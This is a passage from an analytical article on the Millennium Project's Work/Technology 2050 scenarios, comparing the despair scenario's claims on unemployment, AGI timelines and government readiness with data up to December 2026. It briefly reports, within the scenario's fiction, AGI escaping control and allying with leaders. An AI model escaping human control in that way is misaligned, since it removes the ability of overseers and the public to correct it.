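| No basic income is in place | Cash-flow projections to see if and when one is affordable | 6.65 | 6.02 |
| ISTO becomes useless | ISTO as an online platform on the effects of new technologies | 6.65 | 5.82 |
| One attacker kills 125 million people | Liability rules and regulation for synthetic life forms | 6.58 | 6.06 |

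Scores from different panels are not directly comparable, because different people gave them and the scales differed. The government and science panels used a scale of 1 to 10, because participants had asked for a wider one, and the other three used 1 to 5. Doubling a score out of 5 doesn't convert it correctly, since both scales start at 1. For example, the business panel gave 3.37 out of 5 for the effectiveness of introducing a basic income once it is affordable, which is about 6.3 when stretched evenly over the longer scale, not 6.7.

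Most differences between the government panel's scores are too small to mean much. All 22 actions scored between 5.84 and 7.12 for effectiveness, and the tables don't show how far the experts disagreed. The gap between effectiveness and feasibility scores exceeds a point for AI standards and the crime strategy, both of which countries would have to enforce together. The synthetic biology rules also need international enforcement, but the panel rated them nearly as feasible as effective.

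The forecasting agency ranked highest for effectiveness. Daheim and Wintermann cite existing models, such as the German parliament's technology assessment office, and say experts wanted such bodies to be independent of party politics but close enough to politicians to influence decisions. These aims are in tension, and the agency is also a weak answer to the despair scenario, where politicians ignore the futurists they already have.

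Experts disagreed about AI standards. Comments in the Millennium Project's draft range from "really necessary" to a prediction that today's definitions of AI will look comical by 2050. Some thought standards for narrow AI were more urgent because AGI was still largely hypothetical. Others worried about geopolitical tension or questioned whether the International Atomic Energy Agency, the suggested model, has enough enforcement power. The science panel rated a similar proposal 7.08 for effectiveness and 5.83 for feasibility.

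The experts rated a milder version of ISTO than the fictional one, which has some regulatory power. The science panel considered an information system updated rather like Wikipedia, but with more peer review and with conflicting views shown side by side, and gave it ratings of 6.89 and 6.13. The government panel's published comments on ISTO range from "Bingo!" to "too fuzzy as a proposal". None mentions cyberwarfare, which destroys ISTO in the story and is the only problem with it in the scenario. The omission is odd, because the panel was asked to learn from the scenario.

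One expert thought basic income projections would be fairly easy to make but doubted that they would inform policy. The government panel ranked a tax on robotic work as the least effective of its 22 actions, although such a tax helps to fund the basic income in the self-actualization scenario.

### What the ratings can support

The actions came only partly from the national workshops. The press release presents them as workshop results, but the pre-publication draft describes them as also "drawn from" the scenarios. ISTO and the crime strategy appear in Glenn's stories, and he noticed the lack of basic income projections while researching the self-actualization scenario. Workshop participants read about these ideas before making suggestions, so their support isn't independent evidence that the ideas are good.

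But three of the four business actions that the panels rated least effective were ideas Glenn had invented for the self-actualization scenario: a World Cyber Game about self-employment, a World Billionaires Club and cultural messages in advertisements.

None of the scores measures how likely the despair scenario is. An expert could consider mass unemployment very unlikely and still think a forecasting agency worthwhile, or fully expect it and rate every remedy as hopeless.

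The Millennium Project published the final report on 4 September 2019, with the three scenarios in full and a page on each action. According to the pre-publication draft, it had also shared results with government departments in over 50 countries, but this doesn't show that any department acted on them. The press release quotes praise from Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament and chair of its panel on future science and technology, but this isn't evidence of a policy either. A comment from the government panel comes a little closer to policy. It mentions "preliminary conversations" in Finland, Italy, Switzerland and elsewhere about official projections for a basic income, but doesn't connect them to the study.

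### Later retellings

In 2019 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a 40-page edition in German, which its English catalogue lists as Daheim and Wintermann's *Work 2050*. Glenn wrote the short versions of the scenarios. His short version of the despair scenario keeps the gridlock, the workforce figures, the corporate militias and the superintelligence, but leaves out the massacre, the Neo-Luddites, the Son of Noah and ISTO. It adds people who listen only to their own online communities, and nationalist election victories in North America.

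This version is easier to believe, partly because it leaves out the strangest events, but it is harder to examine. Daheim and Wintermann refer readers to the full text for the causes and order of events. They think people have talked enough about dystopian futures of work, and they treat the self-actualization scenario as the central result.

*Zur Zukunft der Arbeit*, a slide talk by Christian Schoon, vice-chair of the German Node, simplifies the story further by dividing it into decades: technology takes states by surprise before 2030, the world watches as if paralysed in the 2030s, and it breaks down in the 2040s. In the original, however, mass unemployment and protests already begin in the early 2020s. Artists have also used the scenarios. According to a February 2024 notice on the Millennium Project's page for the final report, the Inspire project drew on all three and included an exhibition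 at MOMus, a Greek museum organisation.

A ZNetwork article from about 2025 follows the Bertelsmann version closely but credits the scenarios to "German experts". It also makes the despair scenario more partisan, turning conservatives into "far-right reactionaries" and the conflict between taxpayers and the unemployed into one between taxpayers and "hyper-libertarian corporations". In Glenn's text, the rumoured alliance of AGI with political and business leaders might still turn the world around, whereas in the article it is a plan for global authoritarian rule.

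## The scenario's claims compared with events up to December 2026

Glenn did not offer the despair scenario as a prediction, so a better world in 2050 would not prove him wrong. In *Global Scenarios and Implications for Constructing Future Livestock Scenarios*, Glenn (2006) defined a scenario as a story with plausible cause-and-effect links between the present and a future condition. He said that authors sometimes hope their scenarios won't come true. Scenarios of a third world war, for example, let analysts look for ways to prevent one. He therefore thought that asking how often a futurist is right "misses the point", which is to help people make better decisions today.

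In the same paper, however, he wrote that futurists who get something wrong should ask why and adjust their picture of how the world works. He also warned that readers may absorb a writer's assumptions about cause and effect without noticing. It is therefore fair to check the scenario's dated statements as their dates arrive, and to ask whether its causes produce the effects that Glenn describes.

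Luck makes the second check harder, because a world that avoids the despair scenario may have had better governments or may just have been luckier. Herman Kahn, the strategist who introduced scenarios into military planning in the 1950s, built his worst cases from mismanagement and bad luck, and the despair scenario has plenty of both.

### Unemployment in the early 2020s

In the scenario, average world unemployment passes 15–20 percent in the early 2020s. The actual rate was far lower. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, put it at a little under 7 percent in 2020, the worst year of the pandemic. It was down to 5 percent in 2024, according to UN DESA's *Economic recovery is losing steam, new ILO report says*. The ILO's *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth* projects a rate of 4.9 percent for 2026, or 186 million people, whereas 15 percent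 would be about 570 million. Even the 2015 survey panel's average estimate for 2020, 11 percent, was too high.

Different definitions could explain part of the gap. The ILO counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are looking for it and could start soon, so someone who sells fruit on the street for a few hours a week counts as employed. Fakti.bg's *Global unemployment to remain at historic lows* reports that the ILO counts over 2 billion informal workers as employed. Glenn instead puts informal workers in a separate group and counts people "in transition" with the unemployed.

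The claim doesn't hold on a broader measure either. The ILO also estimates a "jobs gap", which counts the unemployed plus people who want work but don't meet the strict definition of unemployment. *Employment and Social Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at 408 million people, or roughly 10 percent of everyone who has a job or wants one.

Using Glenn's categories for today's workforce gives a stranger result. The ILO's figures imply a workforce of about 3.8 billion in 2026:

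| | World in 2026 | Despair scenario in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | About 3.8 billion | 6 billion |
| Unemployed | 186 million (5%) | 2 billion, including people in transition (33%) |
| Informal work | Over 2 billion (more than half) | 2 billion (33%) |
| All other work | Up to 1.6 billion (about 42%) | 2 billion (33%) |

The narrator is appalled that two-thirds of the workforce in 2050 is unemployed or works informally, but the share in 2026 is already above 57 percent. Informal work is less common in the scenario than in 2026. The increase comes from unemployment, which rises more than sixfold as a share of the workforce.

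The fall in employment that the narrator blames on technology also depends on a change of definition. The figure of about 3 billion employed in the early 21st century is roughly right only if it includes informal workers, but the 2 billion for 2050 excludes them. Including informal workers, 4 billion people have some kind of work in the despair scenario, a third more than in the early 21st century, although the workforce has grown faster.

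### Dirty bombs, the UN goals and a recession

In the scenario, terrorists first use dirty bombs in the 2020s. No one is publicly known to have set one off, but the decade has three years left. Even then, such an attack would be weak evidence for the scenario's economic claims, because governments worried about dirty bombs long before they worried about AI.

Glenn's narrator also reports that the world missed most of the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 on poverty, health, the environment and other matters. This will probably prove right. The UN's 2025 progress report found that only 35 percent of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, while 18 percent had slipped below their 2015 level. The scenario deserves only modest credit, because the goals were very ambitious and many people expected the world to miss them. Glenn blames political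 gridlock and distrust of international institutions, but the pandemic, wars and debt have also held countries back.

The same goals are a harder test for the self-actualization scenario, in which the world has essentially ended extreme poverty by 2030. Fakti.bg reports that nearly 284 million workers still live on less than $3 a day.

The mixed-bag scenario has a "Great World Recession II" in 2021, caused by the unlearned lessons of the 2008 financial crisis. A deep world recession did come in 2020, but a virus caused it. The close date could make the forecast look accurate, although anyone using it to prepare would have been watching for trouble in the banks.

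### Is AI already taking jobs?

In the despair scenario, unemployment soars after AGI arrives in the 2030s, so low unemployment in 2026 doesn't refute its central claim. The useful evidence now is whether employers who adopt AI need fewer people, and whether the people they no longer need find other work.

Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 reached 12.4 percent in 2025, or 67 million people, after a two-decade low in 2023, according to Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *World youth unemployment rate rose last year* reports that some of the biggest rises were in high-income countries and links them partly to AI. Glenn's narrator similarly expects high- and middle-income countries to suffer most.

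The worldwide rate rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, though, from 12.3 percent in 2024. An earlier ILO report had put the 2024 figure at 12.6 percent, so the revision was larger than the increase. Slower economic growth also contributed to the rise.

Payroll data give a clearer sign of losses. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations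 where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

Interest rates also rose in those years, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, and the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. That makes AI a likely cause, though payroll records can't show why a manager decided not to hire someone.

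A Danish study from the same year, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and programming. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers and linked their answers to official records. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. Because the survey covered people who already had jobs, it is a weaker test of whether firms hire fewer beginners.

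In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American labour market had changed since ChatGPT's release. It was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.

These findings can all be true because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their employment can fall sharply while total employment hardly changes. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. They support at most the scenario's first step, in which employers replace some workers. They show no sign of the later steps, in which lost wages reduce sales, tax revenue and finally public services.

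The link from joblessness to unrest is easier to see, and it doesn't depend on AI. Tens of thousands of young people protested in Nepal in 2025, with unemployment among their complaints, and the prime minister resigned. Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks* quotes ILO head Gilbert Houngbo warning that countries risk a breakdown in social cohesion if they don't deal with employment problems.

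### The economists' argument and Glenn's reply

Many economists doubt that machines can cause lasting mass unemployment, partly because automation makes goods cheaper. If a machine cuts the labour needed to make a product from ten hours to five, and the price falls enough that customers buy twice as many, the total hours of work stay the same. If they buy three times as many, the industry needs more workers. If people already have all they want of the product, workers do lose their jobs, but customers can spend the money they save on something else, which somebody has to make.

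The other reason is that technology creates new tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe a race between machines taking over old tasks and people gaining new ones. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* that about six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had given about 8 percent of the Danish workers new tasks. Some teachers, for example, had begun checking whether pupils had used AI for homework.

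Glenn replies in the preface to The Millennium Project's final report that machines can learn the new jobs as well as the old ones. In the mixed-bag scenario, AGI learns almost anything much faster than people by the mid-2030s, and training programmes can't keep up. New occupations might still appear every year, but AGI would master them before people finished training for them.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out when each side would be right. They treat work as a range of tasks from simple to complex, with machines moving steadily up the range. If there is no limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, and automation is slow enough, some work always remains for people and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation frees workers faster than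 investment creates uses for them.

The history of new jobs replacing old ones is good evidence about machines that can do some of what people do, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do all of it. Some economists answer that people would still have work, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it earns most. They may be right, but the remaining work might not pay enough to live on. People might also keep jobs where customers want a person, such as in childcare or live music, though no one knows how many billions of jobs that could support.

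Glenn's argument for mass unemployment is reasonable if AGI is cheap and as capable as he assumes. It explains less well what happens before AGI, which is when the trouble in the despair scenario starts, in the early 2020s.

### If AGI arrives before the 2030s

AGI arrives in the 2030s in all three scenarios. In his interview with Emerj, Glenn called it "a good bet" by 2030, so he may have thought the scenarios' date a little late even then. *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance* (Glenn, 2026) cites the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said in 2025 that people in San Francisco expected AGI within three to five years, or by 2028 to 2030. Several forecasts from late 2026 also put comparable systems before the 2030s.

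These dates depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Current AI models write software, translate and answer medical questions, so they don't fit well in the study's category of single-purpose AI. Glenn now calls them "frontier AIs" and considers them a stage before AGI, while many forecasters use AGI to mean a system that matches experts at nearly everything.

An earlier arrival of AGI would leave governments much less time to prepare. In the despair scenario, leaders know about inequality and jobless growth by the mid-2010s and waste the roughly twenty years they have before AGI. If AGI came in 2028, a government that started preparing in December 2026 would have about two years, less than many parliamentary terms, and could fail without being especially foolish or corrupt.

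An earlier date would do even more damage to the two better scenarios. In both, most countries can't afford a basic income until the mid-2030s. If AGI took large numbers of jobs in 2029, people could wait five years or more for the payments meant to help them. AGI might also bring an earlier fall in the cost of living, which is what makes a basic income affordable, but cheap software does not quickly lower rents.

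However, employers may take years to use what AI developers invent. In The Millennium Project's draft conclusions, Glenn's rule of thumb is that technology improves faster than people think but takes longer to apply than seems reasonable. His example is the internet protocol, which dates from the late 1960s but got little public attention until the 1990s. He suspects the delay is now shorter because software can spread over the internet immediately. Regulation, old computer systems and customers who dislike machines could still slow adoption, and that delay may provide most of the time governments get to respond.

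### Have governments prepared?

Glenn's assumption that governments would fail to anticipate AGI looks less accurate now than when he wrote the scenario. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans. These safety measures might help prevent AGI from escaping control, as it does in the scenario, but they would not replace lost wages.

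Measures on job loss exist too, but they mostly collect information. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers who file notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. In July 2025 the United States' AI Action Plan proposed money for retraining displaced workers and a research hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on work. The hub resembles a small version of the forecasting agency that the study's government panel rated highest. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. None of these measures would give an income to people whom retraining doesn't help.

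The pandemic is better evidence about what governments can do in an emergency. In March 2020 a deeply divided United States Congress approved payments of $1,200 to most adults, and Britain promised to pay 80 percent of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to a limit. Both governments acted within weeks. This counts against Glenn's assumption that gridlock would stop governments from supporting people's incomes. But the cause of the emergency was obvious, people expected it to end, and governments borrowed much of the money. Governments would find it much harder to support incomes if permanent unemployment spread gradually, one occupation at a time.

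### Glenn's later work

Glenn has worked mostly on AGI itself since the study. In a report on working life, the Finland Futures Research Centre (2024) describes governing AGI as the Millennium Project's main focus since *Work/Technology 2050*. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* sets out the three phases of its current study. Researchers first put 22 questions to 55 AI leaders. Then 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance. In the last phase, Glenn and four other authors each wrote a scenario of how AGI governance could turn out by 2035.

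The results came out on 15 August 2026 in a 169-page report, *Future AI–AGI*. In its press release, The Millennium Project (2026) warns that humanity may face several AIs more capable than itself "within the next few years".

Glenn also chaired an expert panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The panel included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his January 2026 essay, Glenn lists four proposals for the Assembly to consider: an observatory to track AGI research and give early warnings, an international certification system, a UN convention on AGI, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. After meetings in New York, Glenn (2025) reported that arrangements were under way to brief UN members on the panel's recommendations.

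ISTO was meant to regulate mainly through information, while these proposals rely more on law. Glenn wants national licensing systems and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. He may have become more hopeful about law, or more worried about what happens without it.

The role of unemployment in his argument has also changed. The essay lists massive unemployment, along with lost privacy, propaganda and war, as a possible result of a few countries or companies controlling AGI. In the despair scenario, unemployment causes much of the damage long before superintelligence appears.

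Glenn has not rewritten the despair scenario to match. The version on the Millennium Project's website still has its 2019 copyright notice and still describes unemployment passing 15–20 percent in the early 2020s. Of the three scenarios, Glenn reused only the self-actualization one in a later book on AGI governance, presenting it as a future that AGI makes possible. The closest thing to an update comes from Moritz von Stetten of the German Node, who returned to the work scenarios after discussions with Glenn. According to The Millennium Project's *Anticipating AGI and the Future of Work* (2026), he argues that AGI could lead to a self-actualization economy only with early and effective regulation, and could otherwise worsen inequality and instability.
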